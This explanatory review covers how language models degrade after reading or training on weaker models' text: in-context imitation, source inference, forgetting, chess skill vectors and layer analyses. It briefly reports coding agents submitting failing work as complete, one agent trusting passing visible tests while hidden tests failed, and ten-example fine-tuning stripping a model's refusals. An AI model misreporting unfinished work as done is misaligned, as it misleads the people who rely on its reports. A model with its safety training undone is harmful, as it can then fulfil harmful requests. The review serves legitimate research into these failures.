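# Do language models get worse from reading or training on weaker models' outputs?

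## What would it mean for a model to inherit another model's quality?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Other models wrote much of the text that language models now read and train on. For example, a coding assistant takes over a program that a cheaper model left unfinished, a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, or web pages that a chatbot drafted end up in the next chatbot's training data. If the other model is weaker, meaning that it scores lower on the task when each works alone, some of its faults may carry over with its text. Whether those faults last depends on whether the new model only reads the text or is trained on it.

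### Context and weights

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The text it works from is called its context, which can include instructions, earlier turns of a conversation, documents, tool results and whatever the model has already written. So the model's own output, good or bad, becomes part of the input for its next prediction.

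A model's response to a context depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Developers set the weights in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the algorithm rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. A checker can grade the attempts in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, credits hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power for habits such as self-verification, which appeared without anyone demonstrating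 them. Many current models have a thinking mode that comes from this kind of training, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. A model can inherit mistakes through fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on someone else's text trains it to reproduce that text, including the mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning with a checker rewards only the attempts that pass the check.

What a model reads in its context can change its test score without changing its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a trivia test. It got 64.3% right with no solved examples in its context and 71.2% with a set of them. They called this in-context learning. If good examples can add seven points, bad ones could conceivably take some away.

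### How weaker text gets in, and how long it stays

The most direct way for a model to inherit another model's quality is by reading its output. The weaker model's text can affect the stronger model only while it is in the context. Reading it doesn't change the model itself, so a new session without the text is unaffected.

A model can also inherit another model's quality through training, which changes its weights and so affects every later conversation. A developer may fine-tune a model on text that a different model wrote (off-model fine-tuning). The model that wrote the text is usually the stronger one, as in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", but the same procedure can be used with a weaker teacher. Model-written text can also enter earlier, in pretraining, either because a crawler collects it from the web or because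 the developer adds it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources, alongside public internet data. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of quality or variety that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before.

Faults can also sit in a third place, the files and systems that an agent changes. An agent is a model that runs commands and edits files, and its changes remain after someone clears the context. A file it deleted is still gone, and a wrong line it saved is still on disk. Faults can move between these places too. If a developer later uses the transcripts of a bad session as training data, a problem that would have vanished with the context becomes one in the weights.

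### Quality as a score

To say that a model's quality fell, we need a way to measure it. Most of the research uses a score on a task, such as the share of questions answered correctly, tests that a program passes, or instructions that a reply satisfies. The choice of score can change how bad a result looks. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected work that coding agents had submitted as complete although it did not pass all the hidden tests. On one of their two sources of tasks, the median submission passed 98.4% of those tests, but every submission scored zero on the benchmark's own measure, which counts a task only as solved or not.

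### Worse performance or lost ability?

A model's score can drop because the model can no longer do the task, or because something keeps it from using an ability it still has. The practical way to tell these apart is to make a small change and see whether the old performance returns. The change has to be too small to teach the skill again, or a recovery wouldn't show that the model had kept the ability.

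Sometimes a sentence in the context is enough. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) looked at whether models hold back advice when a person mainly wants support. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this worse than the older GPT-4.1. The researchers then reran 30 scenarios with one added instruction, to reflect and validate and not to advise unless asked, and GPT-5 returned to the older model's level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations, and two further judge models, OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5, confirmed the direction of the result. The skill was there all along, and the default behaviour covered it up. (Why training produced that default is another matter, which outsiders cannot test.)

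When the drop comes from training, the corresponding test is to retrain the model briefly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this test on a model that had learned facts about 100,000 invented people and could answer questions about them. They began training it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from various points in this training, trained each on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from early in the new training scored close to 100%, and those from the end still scored 96%. Since the retraining half didn't contain the answers to the test half, the model must have kept them. It had lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the ability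 to apply what it knows to the question at hand.

Safety training shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning on ten examples took Llama 2, an open model from Meta, from refusing every harmful request in a test set to refusing none, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to rebuild the effects of extensive safety training from nothing. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that reversing such a loss often takes only 50 to 100 samples, whereas reversing real forgetting requires retraining on the full data.

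The two kinds of loss can also happen together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on invented biographies and then on new ones, and watched its recall of one group of old facts collapse, partly return although those facts never reappeared, and then slowly decline. For each old fact *a*, they split the change in the model's raw scores for the possible answers since the start of the new training into two parts:

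*z*ₐ(*t*) − *z*ₐ(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v*ₐ(*t*)

Here *c*(*t*) is the average change over all old facts of the same type (all hometowns, say), and *v*ₐ(*t*) is the rest of the change for that one fact. Subtracting *c*(*t*) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So the collapse was a shared shift toward the new answers, which hid the old facts without erasing them. The slow decline came from damage to individual facts.

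Recovering an ability is good evidence that it survived, but a failure to recover it may only mean that nobody has found the right intervention. Palit and colleagues also give an example of this. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on facts about real products, and its recall of older facts never came back during training, which looked like plain forgetting. Yet most of the old facts returned when they removed a single direction of change from each weight update.

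Reading a weaker model's output doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't remove an ability. But the model may still give the user a worse answer in that session.

### One half-finished program, four things that could go wrong

Suppose a weak model writes half of a program that adds up a household's bank transactions by month, and a strong model finishes it. The finished program gives wrong totals, but the strong model would have got them right if it had started from nothing. Four things could have caused the wrong totals.

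A strong model can inherit wrong content by reading a weaker model's output. Suppose the weak model notes that a bank's file puts the month before the day, when the day actually comes first. The strong model reads the note, has no particular reason to doubt it, and builds on it. Models do reproduce faults from existing code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code at places where programmers had once made mistakes, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. That figure is weaker evidence about the effect of reading than it seems, because the models may already have been trained on the buggy versions, in which case the surrounding code only prompted them to reproduce what they had learned.

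**Unfamiliar style.** The notes are correct, but the weak model names its variables oddly, crams everything into one function and formats its output in a way the strong model never would. Some evidence suggests that untidiness alone does little harm. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents 33 tasks in clean and messy versions of the same code. The overall pass rate differed by 0.9 percentage points, although the difference in single projects reached 5.0 points in one direction and 6.5 in the other. How often agents returned to files they had already visited differed by about a third, so messiness seems to increase effort more than it reduces success. However, messy code is not quite the same as another model's style. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations where one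 model writes the early turns and another writes the last, and attributes many failures to the second model continuing the first one's formatting habits.

The weak model took ninety steps to get this far, and the strong model has to read all of them. That length alone may hurt the strong model's performance, even if every line is true and well written. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell as inputs grew longer, even when models could find all the relevant information and nothing distracting was left. The result covers five models and four tasks, all from 2025 or earlier, so we don't know how large the effect is in current models. Length is still a possible cause to consider, because a struggling model tends to leave a long record.

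The strong model could inherit **a damaged starting state** even if it never sees any of the transcript. For example, the weak model may have overwritten part of the transaction file, or saved a broken date function that three other files now use.

Li and colleagues tested something close to this last case. They took 198 code repositories and machine environments in which agents had left work that was "complete" but failing, and gave them to five other agents with the original request. The new agents saw no transcript and no hint that anything was wrong. On the repository tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started clean. The agents were still capable of the work. From a clean start, each agent passed between 72.8% and 88.4% of the tests that the inherited work failed, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when it started from that work. In one run, Google's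 Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without editing any files. Eleven hidden tests still failed, though the model passes all of them when it writes the package itself.

The earlier agents weren't necessarily weaker, since GLM-5.3 produced some of the failed work and GLM-5.3-Flash, which its name suggests is the lighter version, was among the agents that inherited it. The study therefore measures the harm from taking over failed work, whichever model produced it. The damage was also reversible, since any agent could have discarded the inherited changes and started again, but none did. Once an agent opens a file, the code becomes part of its context, so a bad edit can mislead it just as a false note can.

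Still, broken work seems to matter more than inelegant work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through successive tasks on code that agents had already changed. In 68% of 1,996 later tasks, the code already failed tests from earlier tasks. When it still passed them, it was as good a starting point for the next agent as the human developers' code. An experimenter can separate the effects of state and transcript by keeping one and dropping the other. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) did this by leaving a weaker model's edits in place and withholding its transcript.

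### Compared with what?

Suppose the strong model solves 80% of such tasks when it works alone. A user lets the weak model start each task and switches to the strong one only when the weak one gets stuck. The strong model solves 55% of those tasks. The weak model gets stuck on the hard tasks, so the strong model might have solved only 60% of them from the beginning. In that case, the weak model's text lowered the strong model's success rate by 5 points, and the difficulty of the tasks explains the other 20.

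A matched baseline removes this error by using the same model on the same task and changing only the history. Khraishi and colleagues write it as a difference. For a conversation *e* that model A begins and model B finishes,

δ(A→B, *e*) = *s*(A→B, *e*) − *s*(B→B, *e*)

where *s* is the score and B→B means that B wrote the whole conversation. If the average over many conversations is negative, B did worse after A's text than after its own.

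B's own text may contain mistakes too, though, so this baseline isolates the effect of changing the author but is little use for measuring the effect of errors. That requires a comparison with an error-free history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their own earlier errors are in the context, and that the limits of long contexts don't fully explain this. A third option is to remove most or all of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did so with real conversations and found that one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, with roughly an eighth of the context. This is partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without any history.

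The conclusion can depend on which of these baselines is used. Suppose the strong model solves 60% of tasks after the weak model's history, 60% after its own, and 70% after an error-free history of equal length. The weak model's history did no harm compared with the strong model's own, but either model's errors lowered the success rate by ten percentage points compared with the error-free history.

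Zheng and colleagues found that 150 steps of training on accurate new facts severely lowered a model's score on the old ones. So if a developer fine-tunes a strong model on a weak model's answers and its scores fall, the developer can't yet conclude that the weak model's answers were the cause. Scores might have fallen just as far in a second copy fine-tuned on the same number of better answers to the same questions.

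## Why might a capable model match the quality of the text before it?

If a strong model's answers get worse after it reads weak text, the text must change how it uses the abilities it still has. One explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what an author wrote next, whether or not the author was right. For example, if a web page shows a student's algebra homework and two of the first five answers are wrong, the sixth may well be wrong too. To predict such pages well, the model has to infer how good the student is and continue at that level, rather than put all its probability on the correct answer.

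### Inferring the source

We can write this as a sum over the possible sources *s* of a text:

*p*(next | context) = Σₛ *p*(next | *s*, context) · *p*(*s* | context)

Given the text so far, *p*(next | *s*, context) is the chance that source *s* would write a particular next token, and *p*(*s* | context) is the chance that *s* is the source. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*s* | context) is proportional to *p*(*s*) times *p*(context | *s*), where the prior *p*(*s*) is how likely the source was before the model read anything, and *p*(context | *s*) is the chance that *s* would have written this context. The claim is only that a good predictor's output looks as if the model had a list of sources and worked out the sum, whether or not it does either.

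*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows mathematically that in-context learning arises when the training text is a mixture of simple random processes, because the model then has to infer which "concept" lies behind its context. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) applies the same kind of calculation to large language models. A concept in these papers can be a task or a pattern as well as an author, so the claim that a model infers how competent the author is extends the theory and needs its own evidence.

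An example with invented numbers shows how the inference would work. A context contains ten answers to equally difficult questions. A strong author gets each one right with probability 0.95, and a weak author with probability 0.70. Before reading, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the strong author and 0.1 to the weak one, so the next answer has a 0.925 probability of being right. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a weak author by 0.30/0.05 = 6. Each right answer multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so it takes nearly six right answers to cancel one wrong one. After seven right answers and three wrong ones, the odds of a weak author have risen from 1:9 to about 2.8:1, a probability of 0.74. The probability that the next answer is right is then 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.95, or about 0.77.

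| Wrong answers out of ten | Probability of the weak author | Expected accuracy of the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

One error barely lowers accuracy here, and most of the drop comes between the second and fourth errors. Accuracy can't fall below 0.70, which is its value when the model assigns probability 1 to the author being weak.

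The example assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. If it always chose the most probable answer, it would still be right every time, because even after three errors the right answer has a probability of 0.77. Inferring a weak source would then lower its score only on questions that weak authors tend to get wrong in the same way, such as those involving a popular misconception.

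### Codex and the buggy prompts

OpenAI tested this idea on Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code from GitHub and far weaker than today's models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reasoned that its training made it better described as "trying" to continue a prompt than as "trying" to help the user. They predicted that it would follow confused code with more confused code even when it could do better.

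To check this, they wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 short programming problems. Then they had Codex attempt 158 problems, each after three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. The examples were separate functions and never included the current problem, so bugs in them didn't prevent Codex from writing a correct answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a comment that told it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

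Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the model did worse because the buggy prompts were unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They had also chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in programs that often ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer.

That argument is reasonable for each bug alone but weaker for the whole prompt, because three functions in a row that don't match their descriptions are probably rarer on GitHub than a single buggy one. Correct examples in an equally unusual style would have made a good control, but the experiment didn't include any. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so part of the gap may exist because good examples help.

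Imitation seems to explain the growth with model size better than confusion does, because a larger model should be better at noticing a subtle bug, and so at recognising a careless author, whereas confusion should fade as models improve. But the gap could also grow because larger models solve more problems to begin with. On the ordinary version of the benchmark, the 300-million-parameter Codex solved 13.2% of problems with a single attempt, and the 12-billion-parameter one solved 28.8%. If bad examples made each model lose a third of its solutions, the gap would grow from 4.4 points to 9.6 even though both models were equally prone to imitate.

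*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the Codex result as "unwanted imitation". It notes that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy prompts, so only the relative loss got worse. It argues more generally that predicting human text well means predicting its reasoning mistakes and misinformation as well as its sound arguments, and that larger models are better at predicting all of it.

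The contest gives this argument only weak support. Only one of its 11 winning tasks was in the imitation category, a logic puzzle that people often get wrong. Small models nearly always answered it correctly, while most large ones nearly always got it wrong. However, the correct answer was always "Yes", so a bias towards "No" in the large models would produce the same result. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on it. On several other tasks in the study, performance also fell as models got larger, then improved in still larger ones, so the Codex trend from 2021 doesn't tell us much about current models.

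### When the bad code has to stay

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a much bigger drop in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took correct programs, flipped one operator in each (a plus to a minus, for example), cut the program off after the flip and had four code models write the rest. They call the resulting test set buggy-HumanEval. The models' pass rates fell from 41.1–54.9% with the unaltered beginnings to 0.5–3.1% with the altered ones.

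Most of the drop comes from the bad code being part of the program under test, rather than from imitation. In Codex's test, the bad code sat in other functions. Suppose a function should add each deposit to a bank balance, but the flipped operator subtracts it instead. An ending that was correct for the original code will now fail the tests. To pass, the model has to undo the error further down or write around it. Dinh and colleagues kept only the flips that made the original ending fail.

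In 90% of the failures of the best of the four models, the bug did not change the model's usual completion, which continued as if the line above were correct. A model that imitated a careless programmer would have changed its completions for the worse. Running the finished programs through a separate bug-fixing model also raised the pass rates to 22.5–25.2%, so in many of these programs the buggy line the model was given was probably the only thing wrong.

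Dinh and colleagues also gave the models the same problems without the half-written code, and the pass rates were 3.9–9.3%. Flawed beginnings lowered each model's pass rate by 3 to 6 percentage points from that baseline, compared with 41 to 52 points from the pass rate with correct beginnings. Most of the larger drop is therefore the loss of a useful head start. The remaining few points are a real harm, since a model that could discard bad code would do no worse with it than without it. But this harm comes from errors in the code the model was given, and it is little evidence of whether the model lowered the quality of its own code to match.

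Models can also write bugs from memory. This may partly explain why, in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, GPT-4 correctly completed only 12.27% of bug-prone code, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by searching models' training data for one-line Java bugs and their fixes. In 67% of cases, neither the bug nor its fix appeared there. The models still reproduced buggy lines far more often than fixed ones, and more so when the bug was in the training data. So memory seems to contribute to the problem but not explain all of it. The rest could come from source inference, or the most natural next line may simply be wrong in these places.

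### How much text does it take?

If a model infers its source from evidence, more evidence should move it further. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this into a prediction about the shape of the change. For a concept *c* (a persona, say), its complement *c*′ and a context *x*,

log [*p*(*c* | *x*) / *p*(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x* | *c*′)]

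The log odds of the concept after reading (left side) equal the log odds before reading plus the weight of the evidence (right side). The log odds keep climbing as examples add up, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, rising quickly around 0.5 and then levelling off.

Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They fitted a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used in the fitting. The formula fit this well only when later examples counted for less than earlier ones, whereas each error in the example with ten answers carries the same weight.

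Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), found the same curve when a model picked up a whole identity from its context. They filled the context of Llama 3.3 70B with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, each harmless and too little to identify him on its own. Then they asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents and year of birth. Half of the answers matched Hitler after about six facts, and nearly all did after 15. The model's score for acceptable values also fell, from about 92 to 53 out of 100, on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74.

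Of the results here, this one comes closest to supporting the source-inference account, because the model generalised from one kind of evidence (birthplace, taste in music) to a different kind of behaviour. A model that can do that could conceivably read sloppy comments and then make errors at a sloppy programmer's rate. But facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced almost no shift, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character whom the pretraining text describes well. Hitler is such a character, but it's unclear whether "a mediocre programmer" or "last year's cheap chatbot" is.

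The shift could also be limited to part of a context. When Berczi and colleagues put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant, the model took on the persona for tagged questions but answered untagged ones much more like it normally did. So a model may be able to learn about a source from a passage without imitating that source everywhere.

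A reader who repeated part of the experiment got output from Llama saying that the user seemed to be piecing together a biography. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that a persona shift from context alone is "largely role-play". On this reading, the model infers that the user wants a character and plays it. Such a model, given bad code, should infer that almost nobody wants more bugs, whereas a model that infers the author would continue the code badly.

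Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, removed some of that ambiguity by having the user explicitly tell the model to respond to every question in a certain way, for example with the word "USA" or with a Russian translation. In the next 1 to 50 turns, which the researchers scripted, the assistant does something else, such as writing "EU" or translating into French. The model then responds to a new question by itself. Each of the 13 models followed the instruction much less as the scripted turns accumulated, in at least some versions of the test.

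The number of turns this took varied widely between models. When the responses were fixed phrases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% compliance or less after one scripted turn, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 16. Llama 3.3 70B still complied 95% of the time after 50. Scores on a hard science test didn't predict how well models resisted fixed phrases, and had only a weak positive relationship with how well they resisted longer, more varied responses.

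Most models resisted varied text better than repeated phrases. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 started following the pattern after one or two repetitions of a fixed phrase, but took 43 turns when the scripted responses were translations, code or full answers. Source inference doesn't obviously predict this difference, since forty French translations are as clear a pattern as forty repetitions of "EU". Circuits that copy repeated text, which the next section covers, may be part of the reason. A weaker model's transcript is mostly varied text, so a model would probably start to follow it more slowly than the fixed-phrase results suggest.

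Another result does look like the prior in the formula. When scripted turns said the opposite, models followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time. When the two phrases were swapped, they complied 18% of the time. The difference was far larger for Claude Opus 4.6 across the value and factual phrases, at 87% compared with 6%. A pattern that goes against a model's training evidently needs more repetition before the model will continue it.

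The reasoning that Hermes-4 70B, an open model, wrote before its replies suggests that several processes lead to the same outcome. In one case, it wrote that the user must have wanted French all along and that the instruction was a mistake. In another, it wrote that the assistant was probably programmed to avoid negative statements, and then continued the same way, which is nearly explicit source inference. In a third, it wrote that it would put "USA", then put "EU".

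These tests of dose measured whether a model took on a persona or kept to an instruction, not the quality of its work. A model that writes "EU" hasn't necessarily become worse at arithmetic, for example. The results make it plausible that a few bad examples can have little effect while a few more have a large one, but "six facts" and "16 turns" are not estimates of how many errors a coding assistant can safely read.

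### Does reinforcement learning break the link?

The main objection to the source-inference account is that it describes a model fresh from pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass a check, so a likely continuation that fails the check gets no reward. If the training includes flawed contexts, the best strategy is to notice the flaws and answer correctly anyway. A model with a lot of this training might therefore recognize a weak author's mistakes and avoid repeating them, even if it could imitate them well.

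Some of Camassa and Shiller's results seem to support the objection. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2's compliance on the varied responses rose from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. But each comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off, so it shows the benefit of reasoning before answering (a remedy discussed in the section on a model's own mistakes) and doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on the weights.

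A comparison of three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, comes closer to that. After fine-tuning on example responses alone, the model complied 4% of the time on the varied responses. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 22%. The next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, is the training that the objection relies on, and compliance stayed at 22%. But that training rewards correct answers, while the test measured obedience. A better test would be to give all three versions a mathematics problem after a series of wrong solutions and check which ones still solve it.

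In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, while the model goes on predicting what that character would say. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, later training would raise the formula's prior for a competent source, but the model would still infer the source from the text before it.

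In the example with ten answers, suppose that training cuts the prior for the weak author from 0.1 to 0.001. After three errors, the probability of that author is only 0.02, and expected accuracy is still 0.94. After five errors, the probability is 0.63, and accuracy falls to 0.79. So a well-trained assistant could read a fair amount of bad text with almost no loss of accuracy and still get worse after somewhat more of it. If reinforcement learning had completely replaced imitation, more bad text wouldn't matter as long as the model could recognise it as bad. On the fixed phrases, where the conflict with the instruction is hard to miss, GPT-5.2 with reasoning followed the instruction only about 64% of the time. That is far better than without reasoning, but it suggests that earlier text still has some influence.

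## What happens inside a model that follows poor text?

A model may score badly because it inferred that a weak author wrote the text, because it copied a mistake, or because irrelevant text interfered with its answer. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Each layer of the model updates a list of numbers for every token, and the model uses the last layer's numbers to predict the next token.

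Chess is a good place to start, because players have ratings that measure their skill and a chess engine can judge any move.

### A chess model that plays worse after bad moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million human games. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules, but the larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

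A model can predict human games more easily if it has some idea of how good the players are. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger model, but only 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights. This control shows how much a probe can work out from the moves alone, so the difference of about 21 points came from training.

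Karvonen then had the model play from boards set up with 20 random moves. Its win rate against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The model seems to have treated the random moves as weak players' moves and continued as those players would have.

The probe result is weak evidence by itself. The probe had only two possible outputs, and a random opening isn't much like either group's games. Karvonen got stronger evidence by changing the activations. The average activations in 2,000 low-skill games, subtracted from the average in 2,000 high-skill games, give a list of 512 numbers, the skill vector *v*. During play, Karvonen added a multiple of it to the activations *x*:

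*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. The table gives win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and starting board | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

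The improvements are stronger evidence than the declines, since almost any disturbance could make a model play worse. Adding one fixed list of numbers can't teach a model chess, so after a random opening the larger model must still have had much of the ability it wasn't using. The two models also played about equally badly on random boards, even though one is normally much better. We would expect this if both were imitating the same weak players.

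The vector restored about half of the larger model's loss, 26.5 of 52.9 points. The rest could be hidden ability that the vector, a crude average, doesn't recover. But random moves also produce unusual positions, some of them already losing, and a model trained on human games may be less able to play them. We can't tell how much of the remaining loss is due to the positions without knowing how an equally strong player would do from the same boards.

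### When the model is told how well to play

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examines what happens inside a chess model when it imitates weak players. The model, Maia-2, predicts the move that a human with a given rating would make. It receives the rating as an input rather than inferring it from earlier moves, so the study can't show whether bad text makes a model lower its estimate of the author's ability, only what might happen once that estimate is low.

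They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Then they trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy varied little between ratings (a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points). But at the ratings where Maia-2 had not yet found the best move, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept. For example, the activations would represent a threat to a knight, but the model would neither move the knight nor defend it.

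Jiao and colleagues tested whether that information could still produce good moves by retraining only the output layer, which converts the final activations into a choice of move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts. On new positions, accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning to correct for low-rating activations. The activations at low ratings therefore contained nearly everything that the output layer needed.

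The study used only positions where Maia-2 was already known to find the best move at some rating, so the result doesn't apply to moves it never finds. The concepts describe the current board, not plans several moves ahead. Within those limits, the study supports Karvonen's conclusion that weak play can hide what a model still represents. Neither study shows that language models do the same with weak prose or code.

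### False examples and the late layers

The best-known early study of language models that follow wrong examples is *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt. They gave models classification tasks with up to 40 solved examples. In one condition, every label was false in a consistent way, so in a toy task all vegetables might be labelled "sport". The models are now old, and the clearest results come from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

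Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J got 65.5% right after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it became increasingly likely to choose the specific wrong label that the examples gave to that kind of item, so it was following the false examples rather than just being confused by them.

Halawi and colleagues then looked at what the model would have answered if it had stopped early. Normally, only the last layer's activations go through the output matrix *W*, which converts them into a score for each possible token. A technique called the logit lens does the same with the activations *h* from an earlier layer *ℓ*:

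scores at layer *ℓ* = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*_ℓ)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix. The logit lens involves no new training, so it finds an answer only if the answer is already in a form the model's own output step can use. A probe can find information the model never uses.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. After a "critical layer", it rose with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Skipping every layer after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only 1.5 points with true ones. The researchers called this effect "overthinking" because the later layers made the answers worse after false examples.

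Most of the damage came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as skipping the late layers entirely. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, they make "B" more likely. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with false labels. After "beet", for example, such a head attends to the false label "sport" that followed "tomato" and "garlic", and makes "sport" more likely.

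They used only the toy task to choose the five heads that best fitted this description, about 1% of the heads in GPT-J. Switching them off closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads barely helped.

Even with the late layers skipped, though, most of the gap remained. GPT-J still did 16 points worse after false examples than after true ones, so the middle layers didn't contain an undamaged set of right answers. Skipping late layers also helped other models much less, with GPT2-XL gaining 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX 0.9. It's also unclear whether lower accuracy is always a failure, because a user who swaps all the labels consistently may want the model to follow the new scheme. But random labels, which define no scheme, also lowered GPT-J's accuracy, by about half as much.

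### Newer models

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) again found good early answers and worse late ones, this time in the newer models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used this pattern to build a safeguard in which the model answers as soon as some layer is confident enough. If no layer is, the model ignores the context and answers from the question alone.

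The claim about copying heads has held up less well. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families could work out a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation a set of examples used. One false example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. When the false example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on that task, the wrong answer used the false example's operation 81% of the time, even though correct examples outnumbered it.

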